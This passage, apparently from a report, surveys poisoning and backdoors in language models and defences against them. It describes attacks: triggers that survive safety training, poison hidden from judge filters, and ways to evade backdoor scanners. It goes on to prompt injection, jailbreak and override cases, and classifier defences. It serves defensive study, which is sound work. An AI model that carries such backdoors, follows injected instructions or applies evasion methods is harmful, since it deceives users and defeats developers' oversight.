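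Safety training did remove the part of the harmful-request backdoor that would be useful to an attacker. The trigger still changed the model's behaviour, but often by making it produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, trained on only 5 per cent of OLMo's usual data, were too weak to learn the pattern properly. Hubinger and colleagues had reported in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, especially in large models, but they had planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data. Neither result shows what would happen to a harmful-request backdoor that a full-sized commercial model learned from the web.

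The gibberish attack survived with much less poison, down to 0.001 per cent of the 100 billion tokens, or a million tokens. It did not clearly survive at 0.0001 per cent, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is between these two amounts. The two teams wrote their poison differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to assume that 250 documents would be enough for an attack to survive once a developer has finished training.

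### False medical text that the benchmarks missed

For a medical chatbot, false statements in ordinary prose are a more realistic danger than gibberish. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, studied this risk in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, with Daniel Alber as first author. They altered a copy of the Pile, a popular public training set, and trained their own models on it rather than attacking a live system.

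The team used a language model to write the false articles and, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, produced 150,000 of them within 24 hours. Replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens with false claims about vaccines took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. Both the amount of false text and its effect were small, but a patient asking a sincere question could still get a harmful answer.

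More seriously, the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models, even though they were more likely to repeat medical errors, according to the study's summary, quoted in *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a separate study from October 2025, reports a similar result. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about the same on three medical benchmarks after being fine-tuned on poisoned medical data.

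A benchmark of exam questions can miss this kind of poisoning because it covers all of medicine, and an attacker who lies about one vaccine may affect none of the questions. A model can also pick the right option from a list and still write something false when a patient asks in their own words. To find the problem, a developer would have to test the attacked subject directly, without knowing which subject it is. Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to screen a model's answers.

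### The argument over the Pravda network

The best-known claim of a real attack concerns Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites. According to a copy of NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database, the network has 150 domains aimed at 49 countries. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, by the count of the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. The sites publish nothing original; Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that they republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be written for chatbots rather than people, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

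NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) came to a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They entered 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025).

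Both figures can be accurate, because they measure different things. NewsGuard chose false claims that the network was already spreading. Its audits usually put each claim to a chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. A hypothetical chatbot might repeat a false claim in 5 per cent of its answers to neutral questions, 20 per cent of its answers to leading questions and 75 per cent of its answers to propagandists. An audit with equal numbers of each would report 33 per cent, and one with only neutral questions would report 5 per cent.

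With only 13 prompts, the choice of each one can also change the result substantially. If one prompt drew a false answer 65 per cent of the time and the other 12 never did, the overall rate would be 5 per cent. Alyukov and colleagues call their work a preliminary audit. They included some of NewsGuard's questions, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no references to Pravda sites for the one about whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. The UTS writer tried that question and another of NewsGuard's on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. The writer calls this test anecdotal, and companies may also have corrected these answers after the audit.

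Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If the only pages about a rumour in a small Ukrainian town come from the Pravda network, a chatbot that searches the web will find those pages, whether or not anyone meant to influence chatbots. This is reassuring for ordinary users, since most of them ask about subjects that reputable outlets cover.

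But a data void doesn't rule out grooming, because somebody who wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish where nobody else does. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming in the same way, and Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, treats both accidental exposure and deliberate manipulation as real. The two sides disagree mainly about how often the problem occurs and whether the network's owners intended it. Counting chatbot answers can help establish how often it occurs but can't show intent.

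Neither audit shows that Pravda has poisoned a model's training. Even Sadeghi and Blachez write about the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests pages that a chatbot fetches while answering. A later section covers that kind of attack. The network's claims could also enter training data through Wikipedia. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. A link alone adds almost no text to a training set, but an editor who relies on the linked page may copy its claim into the article.

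The network's size is not good evidence of success either. Much of what Pravda publishes is copied, and developers remove duplicates from training data, although translations would be harder to catch. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to train a model to respond to a phrase that previously meant nothing, whereas a model that trains on a false story about Zelensky also trains on accurate reports about him.

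An auditor could tell the two routes apart by asking the same model the same questions with web search switched on and off. If the false answers disappeared without search, they had come from the web. If they remained, the auditor would next compare models trained before and after the network began publishing a particular claim. Only the developer could then check whether the claim came from Pravda's pages or from one of the many outlets it copies.

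## Defences against poisoned training data

To check whether a chatbot's false claim came from the Pravda network's pages, a developer needs a provenance record, a list of where and when each training document was obtained. Once somebody has identified a bad source, the developer can use the record to delete everything from it. However, the record doesn't keep poisoned documents out beforehand, and any model already trained on that source needs retraining.

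Carlini and colleagues also suggest publishing such records in a public log, as the issuers of website security certificates do, though they did not build one. The log would prevent someone who compiled a list of web addresses from secretly giving different lists to different users.

### Checking that a page has not changed

A cryptographic hash can show whether a web page or image has changed since it was added to a dataset. The person compiling the dataset publishes the hash of each item with its address. Anyone who later downloads the content recomputes the hash and discards whatever doesn't match. This stops an attacker from poisoning the dataset by buying an expired domain and replacing its content, provided the content was clean when it was first hashed.

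Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten image datasets in their study, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made 75 per cent of the requests to the domains they had bought. Hashes help only if download programs check them. Two older datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

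Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes also discards harmless data, because websites resize and re-encode images for legitimate reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match it.

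### Slower and less predictable snapshots

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, whose articles are supposed to change. The attack there depends on knowing when the snapshot program will copy an article, so Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order. English Wikipedia takes about 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the program copies articles in random order over 24 hours, the chance that it copies a particular article while a bad edit is in place is about 2.5/24, or 10 per cent. An attacker who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts would have a better chance.

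Wikipedia could also copy each article, wait a day, and then apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Estimates based on past edits, rather than a trial, suggest that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. The snapshot would be one day older, which hardly matters to a developer. Both measures work less well for rarely edited articles and for languages with few editors, and neither stops false statements that editors find plausible.

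Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no editors and no trusted earlier version of each page. Carlini and colleagues mention trusting content only if it appears on many websites. For text, a network like Pravda could get around this by publishing the same content on many sites. Deduplication would remove many of the copies, but probably not the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, since they shared little except a short trigger phrase.

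### Filters that read the text

Schuster and colleagues' filter for improbable sentences failed once the attacker used phrases from real tweets. A developer can now have a language model check each document for signs of manipulation. Draganov, Dur and colleagues tested this defence in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) on the question-and-answer data that developers use for fine-tuning.

Simple filters worked very well against an ordinary backdoor triggered by the odd word "BadMagick". One filter searched for unusually frequent words and found every poisoned example with no false alarms. A language model used as a judge also found them all, but wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the clean examples.

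The researchers then made poisoned training data that looked harmless. They gave one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer 52,000 general questions briefly. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "sterling", and every answer in which a judge model detected any favour towards the subject. The remaining answers included "59°", in response to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

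Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the attacker's subject when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The judge in this test knew the subject and exactly how the attack worked.

| Attacker's subject | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by the informed judge | Every answer reworded by another model |
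|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Even the informed judge flagged less than 6 per cent of the poisoned answers. A judge that didn't know the subject flagged 1.2 per cent of the pro-British ones, less than the 7.8 per cent of clean answers it flagged by mistake. The researchers think teacher and student share associations between subtle wording and particular subjects, but haven't identified the wording responsible.

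This attack requires far more control over the training data than slipping a few pages into a web crawl. In the main tests, the whole dataset was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Developers who fine-tune on a dataset supplied by someone else are most at risk.

### Finding the examples that stand out

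If reading the text doesn't reveal the poison, the model's internal vectors might. Tran, Li and Madry proposed this for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models that process program code. It works like this:

1. Train a model on all the data, poison included.
2. Take the model's internal vectors for all the examples with one label, and subtract their average from each.
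3. Find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction, discard the highest scores and train again.

Suppose ten examples share a label. Four clean ones have the vector (0, 1), four have (0, −1), and two poisoned ones have (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). Subtracting it turns the clean vectors into (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones into (4, 0). These vectors vary most in the first number, so each example's score is the square of that number, which is 1 for the clean examples and 16 for the poisoned ones.

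In the original experiments, the defence removed many and often all of the poisoned images, and after retraining the backdoor had almost no effect. It fails when the poisoned examples don't stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images whose internal vectors resembled those of clean ones. Of the 800 images in each test, 100 were poisoned. The defence flagged 135 images, and in most tests none of those were poisoned, whereas a random 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images.

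The method also suits classifiers better than chatbots, because ordinary text has no labels to sort it by and training a large language model twice is very expensive. Draganov and colleagues applied it to embeddings of their question-and-answer pairs, but it made practically no difference. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 Mini, named Reagan 78 per cent of the time both after this filter and after random deletions.

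### Voting by separately trained models

Partition voting limits how much any one document can affect the answer, without trying to detect the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020) proved in *Deep Partition Aggregation* how strong this limit is. The developer uses a hash of each document to assign it to one part of the training data, trains a separate model on each part and takes the answer with the most votes. Adding a document doesn't move any of the others, so it affects only one model.

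Suppose that 51 models vote, 40 for one answer and 11 for another. One poisoned document can turn at most one model, which takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, so the gap shrinks by two. The number of documents that the result is certain to withstand is half the gap, rounded down:

⌊(40 − 11) / 2⌋ = ⌊14.5⌋ = 14

After 14 poisoned documents, the vote is at worst 26 to 25 and the answer stands. A fifteenth can change the answer by making the vote 25 to 26, but only if each of the 15 documents lands in a different part of the training data and switches a model's vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the initial gap between the two is even, the vote may withstand one fewer poisoned document, depending on how ties are broken.

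Altering a document counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may go to a different part. The same vote can therefore withstand only seven altered documents.

On a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the results for at least half of the test images would withstand more than 500 added or deleted training images. On a harder collection of small photographs, the number was nine. The guarantee holds whichever images the attacker adds or deletes, up to that number. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it extends to backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that no defence can do much better, but this relies on a conjecture.

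Voting is hard to apply to large language models because each voting model would be trained on so little text. About 260 billion tokens suit a model with 13 billion parameters. Split among 51 models, those tokens would give each 5.1 billion, enough for about 255 million parameters. Training would take no more computation in total, but the developer would have 51 weak models instead of one good one. Fully training 51 models of the original size would require 13 trillion tokens of separate text, and every reply would require running all of them.

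Fifty-one models would be too few to withstand 250 poisoned documents. The winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes, so at least 500 models would have to agree almost unanimously. Each would be trained on around 520 million tokens, enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which is far smaller than BERT. Chatbots also write free text, so the models would have to vote on every token, and even good models often predict different next words.

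### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Companies that download a model can't inspect its training data, but they can look for a backdoor in the model itself. Defences at this stage generally require white-box access and a small set of clean data, according to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or what it does.

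The scanner takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It works in these steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Do this under 510 settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
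3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, and rank them by how strongly the model reacts.

The ranking combines several signs that a trigger is present: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes more predictable, and that output differs sharply from the usual reply. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

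According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) with backdoors that always produced the same fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For a backdoor that made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

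Other researchers have found types of backdoor that this kind of search misses. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, with the same number of settings as Microsoft's, on 18 models whose bad behaviour was triggered by a type of task rather than a string. The scanner got the models to show the bad behaviour but found no trigger string in any of them, because they had none. It also detected only two of four models that had ordinary triggers.

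In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it. Generating texts this way is a simpler test than running the full scanner, but the result suggests that memorised examples don't always surface.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with about 800 backdoored models. It assumes that the defender knows what behaviour to look for, such as obeying harmful requests. One method tried about 24,000 words and word pieces in roughly 150 prompts each, and it recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the true trigger on the list, which a real defender could not count on. Methods that searched for a trigger by calculation never found it. They found strings that made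 the model obey harmful requests in general, and attackers can find such strings for many clean models too.

Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones.

A developer can also watch for a backdoor activating, even without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, can do this with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random triggered input higher than a random normal one. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so other backdoors may leave different traces.

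Asking a model questions can reveal some attacks. Draganov and colleagues asked a model with a planted bias towards Reagan about its favourite things, and a judge noticed something wrong in every test. However, the judge also reported a problem in 30 per cent of the tests on a clean model, and it did much worse when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor by further training

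A developer who finds or suspects a backdoor could try to train it away. Safety training failed to do this in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The model apparently learned to show the behaviour only in response to the exact trigger.

A later method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal vectors, rather than its prompts, in ways that bring out the unwanted behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. However, a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to check that the backdoor has gone.

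### Checking medical answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' false vaccine articles contained no trigger, so a search for one would find nothing. The researchers proposed checking the model's answers instead. Their program compares the medical relationships stated in an answer, such as which disease a drug treats, with those in a biomedical knowledge graph, and flags answers that the graph doesn't support. This can catch a false statement whether it came from poisoned training data or from an ordinary mistake.

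*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that the check caught 91.9 per cent of harmful answers, with a precision of 81.3 per cent and an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since the catch rate and F1 score imply a precision nearer 80 per cent. Either way, about one flagged answer in five was harmless.

A much higher proportion of alarms could be false in a hospital than in a test, because harmful answers should be rarer there. If half of the test answers were harmful, a precision of 80 per cent would mean about 23 false alarms for every 100 harmless answers. At the same rates, if only one answer in 100 were harmful, the check would catch 92 of the 100 harmful answers in 10,000 and wrongly flag nearly 2,300 harmless ones. The graph also has to be up to date, or the check will flag correct statements about new treatments.

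### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from poison that nobody had designed to get past the defence in question.

| Defence | Attacker in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | Any attacker, by proof | Holds up to the certified number of documents |
| Exact hashes | Any attacker who changes content later, by cryptography | Hold if the first version was clean |
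| Language-model filter | Screened the poison with a similar filter first | Failed |
| Spectral signatures | Hid the poison, but not specifically from this method | Worked at first, then failed |
| Random or delayed snapshots | None; estimates from past edits | Untested |
| Microsoft's scanner | Planted backdoors without trying to evade it | Found 88% of those with a fixed output |
| Latent adversarial training | Planted backdoors without trying to evade it | Improved removal |
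| Knowledge-graph check | Wrote false articles without trying to evade it | Caught about 92% |

An attacker who uploads a finished model has the most room to adapt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker trained the model to ignore near misses, because fragments of the trigger then no longer work. The attacker can also run the published method on the model and upload it only if the scan finds nothing. Someone who can only post web pages doesn't control the training and can't check the result this way. An obvious way to evade the knowledge-graph check is to lie about something the graph leaves out, such as a dose.

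### What developers report doing

MITRE D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, doesn't yet list any against poisoned training data. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends securing the systems that build and deploy a model, testing the model with simulated attacks, and monitoring it in use. The company describes its scanner for backdoored models as one component of such a layered defence. It acknowledges that the scanner can't examine models available only over the internet, works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and may miss some triggers.

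Microsoft also runs malware scans on prominent models in Foundry, its service for AI developers. These scans find malicious code hidden in a model's files, but not a backdoor in the weights, which contains no code. Microsoft doesn't say whether it runs the new scanner on Foundry's models.

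## Adversarial prompts and the defences against them, 2022 onwards

A chatbot with clean training data and no backdoor can still follow instructions that it should ignore. An attacker only has to send it an adversarial prompt or leave one where it will read it. Developers have responded by training models to rank instructions, marking text from untrusted sources, running classifiers on conversations, and designing the surrounding software so that a model that follows such a prompt can do little damage.

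### Why instructions and data are not separate

NIST has compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that programmers can prevent with parameterised queries. With a parameterised query, a website sends the database its command and the visitor's text separately, so nothing in the text can become part of the command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because no such fix exists for language models.

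Developers put special markers between the system prompt, the user's message and any fetched document, but the model receives these markers as tokens in the same sequence as the text. It learns in training how to respond to them, and nothing outside the model enforces that response.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an instruction to answer only in French. A model might begin the summary in English 97 times in 100 and in French 3 times (the numbers are invented). Better training can reduce the 3 to 1, or to 0.01, but it can't guarantee zero the way a parameterised query does.

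### Jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes adversarial prompts by the parties involved: the business that built the application, the person using it, and outsiders whose text the application reads. People often call all of these attacks injections, which hides who is attacking whom.

In a jailbreak, a user talks the model out of rules that its developer trained into it, for example to get help with making a weapon. In a direct prompt injection, the user overrides the instructions of the business running the chatbot. This can involve nothing dangerous, as when a customer gets a car dealer's chatbot to offer a car for a dollar. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the chatbot reads, and the user may never see them.

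| Attack | Who writes the text | What it overrides | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Safety rules learned in training | The public |
| Direct injection | The user | The operator's system prompt | The operator |
| Indirect injection | An outsider | The user's request | The user |

A defence against one of these attacks may not stop another. A classifier that detects information about weapons can stop a jailbreak, but it would not flag an injected order to forward an email as harmful.

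### The remote-work bot and the first hidden instructions

In September 2022 Twitter users took over a bot that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and promoted remote jobs for the website Remoteli.io. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), they got it to repeat embarrassing and ridiculous phrases. The bot also followed instructions that didn't specify the wording, including one, mentioned by Gizmodo, to make a threat against the president.

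The episode resembled the abuse of Tay's "repeat after me" command, but Remoteli.io's bot could be abused without a forgotten command, because GPT-3 would follow many kinds of instruction and the bot gave it strangers' tweets to read. The data scientist Riley Goodside had pointed out the weakness a week earlier, using the example of a translation program, and the programmer Simon Willison named it "prompt injection". In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that his amusement had turned to concern because he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection.

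The users who hijacked the bot talked to it directly, but *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, showed that an attacker didn't have to. The researchers put instructions in material that an application would read during normal use, and the model followed them. In a test with a search application built on GPT-4, one planted passage led the model to look up a second. The researchers also hid an instruction in an image, which they believed was the first example of its kind.

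Indirect injection became more serious once chatbots could take actions as well as produce text. If an assistant can read and send email, a stranger's message could make it forward the whole inbox. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application in a résumé that a recruiter's program will score. This attack needs only one sentence, whereas the résumé attack by Schuster and colleagues required placing hundreds of lines in a training corpus and waiting for the model to be retrained.

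### How small failure rates add up

A filter that stops 95 per cent of attacks sounds strong, but attackers can try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

or about 64 per cent. After 100 attempts it is over 99 per cent.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a filter always failed in 5 per cent of situations and never in the rest, an attacker facing a random situation would have a 5 per cent chance of success after one attempt and the same chance after 20. Measured results tend to lie between this case and full independence. The table compares published results for Anthropic's Claude models with the results expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from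 Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success in one attempt | Success within more attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
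| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Only the last two rows of the table come from the same test, so progress can be measured only between those two. The table shows that the success rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In the test used for the last two rows, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

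### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to give most weight to the system prompt, less to the user and least to web pages and other tool results. They still wanted it to follow instructions from lower sources when these fit its purpose. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't become a gardening adviser.

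They generated two kinds of training example. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. To teach it to disregard conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them, or to refuse if it could not continue. For web browsing, they trained another model to write injections, rewarding it when the injections worked, and used the results as examples of what to ignore.

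The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary tasks. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63 per cent, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. In one test, the system prompt asked for a Spanish translation and the user's text contained an order to print a command. The comparison model printed the command, while the one trained to resist attacks translated the order.

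Robustness to jailbreaks also rose by more than 30 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt was much less effective than training.

The trained model scored about as well as the other model on general ability, and because the defence is part of the weights, it adds almost no computation when the model runs. However, the trained model more often refused innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues chose both sets of prompts to be difficult and did not expect a noticeable loss in ordinary use. They thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

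A more detailed ranking may help in products with many sources of text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level ranking and a training method that penalises violations of the top level more heavily than violations of lower levels.

OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a 99.99 per cent success rate in defending against users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. For indirect injections, the rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so failures fell by a factor of about 18.

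This is a large improvement, but 0.21 per cent is still about two failures in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI used GPT-Red in training and testing, so the score is mainly evidence about attacks like GPT-Red's.

### Marking untrusted text

A developer can also change untrusted text before the model reads it, to make its origin more obvious. Microsoft's researchers call this spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three methods. Delimiting puts a marker at the beginning and end of the text, marking repeats one throughout, and encoding rewrites the text in a code the model can read. The developer then uses the system prompt to tell the model to treat anything in that form as data. The researchers found that this significantly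 reduced successful attacks across several models and tasks.

Google tested a version for its Gemini models on emails. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the software inserted a special token every eight characters into the sender's name, the subject and the body. A 2,000-character email would therefore get 250 extra tokens. English text normally takes about one token for every four characters, so the model's input would grow from roughly 500 tokens to at least 750.

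The Gemini team found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's wording, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. The model could still summarise the email reasonably well. This is useful, but spotlighting was designed to make the model take into account where text came from, and the model hadn't necessarily learned to do that. The protection may therefore vary with an attack's language and wording, so a result for one collection of attacks may not hold for another.

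Spotlighting adds little overhead and needs no retraining, and Microsoft uses it in its products. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it alongside hardened system prompts and Prompt Shields, a tool that looks for injections. David C recommends marking to make attacks harder. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways.

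### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Safety classifiers had protected BlenderBot from rude messages, but a chatbot that knows a lot of chemistry could help a novice make a weapon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. A novice would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is less dangerous.

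Anthropic builds the classifiers like this:

1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is not. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but explaining how to obtain restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a language model without safety training write many requests and answers for each category.
3. Translate and reword these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have another model invent new attacks.
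4. Train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the chatbot's output, adding plenty of harmless text to limit false alarms.

The output classifier can't wait for the end of a reply, because people expect to see an answer as the model writes it. It therefore estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training reduces

λ × ordinary language-model loss + Σ error in predicting the final label

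where the sum runs over every position in the reply and λ sets how much the ordinary loss counts. If the scores for four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, the software stops the reply at the third token. A low score afterwards makes no difference. During training the researchers therefore gradually moved from using each score separately to using the highest score so far, which would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

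Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An estimated 183 took an active part, for a total of about 4,700 hours, though the total could be as low as 3,200. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports reached that level of detail on more than six questions.

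The scoring probably made the system look weaker than it was, because a very long answer could earn marks without being much use. But real attackers might work harder than people who get paid as soon as they reach half the usual detail. The exercise also revealed a fault in the surrounding software, which could let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

The version that withstood these attacks was impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a more tolerant version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 of the 5,000 real conversations in the test. Running the chatbot with it took 23.7 per cent more computation. But nobody had paid hundreds of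 people to try to break this version, so the best evidence of robustness and the best evidence of practicality come from different systems.

The researchers argue that even an imperfect barrier helps if making a weapon takes many steps. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten independent steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. That chance rises if the attacker can try repeatedly and falls as more steps are needed. A universal jailbreak removes the protection that many steps provide, because the steps are then no longer independent.

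### The cheaper classifiers of 2026

The earlier output classifier checked only the reply, which could look harmless without the question. Dinan and colleagues had found the same problem in ordinary conversation in 2019. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which assesses the reply together with the request. This improved robustness but needed about 50 per cent more computation.

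To save money, the researchers arranged the checks in two stages. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because each one only leads to another check.

In the final system, the classifier that needs less computation is a linear probe. It adds little work because it reads vectors the chatbot has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

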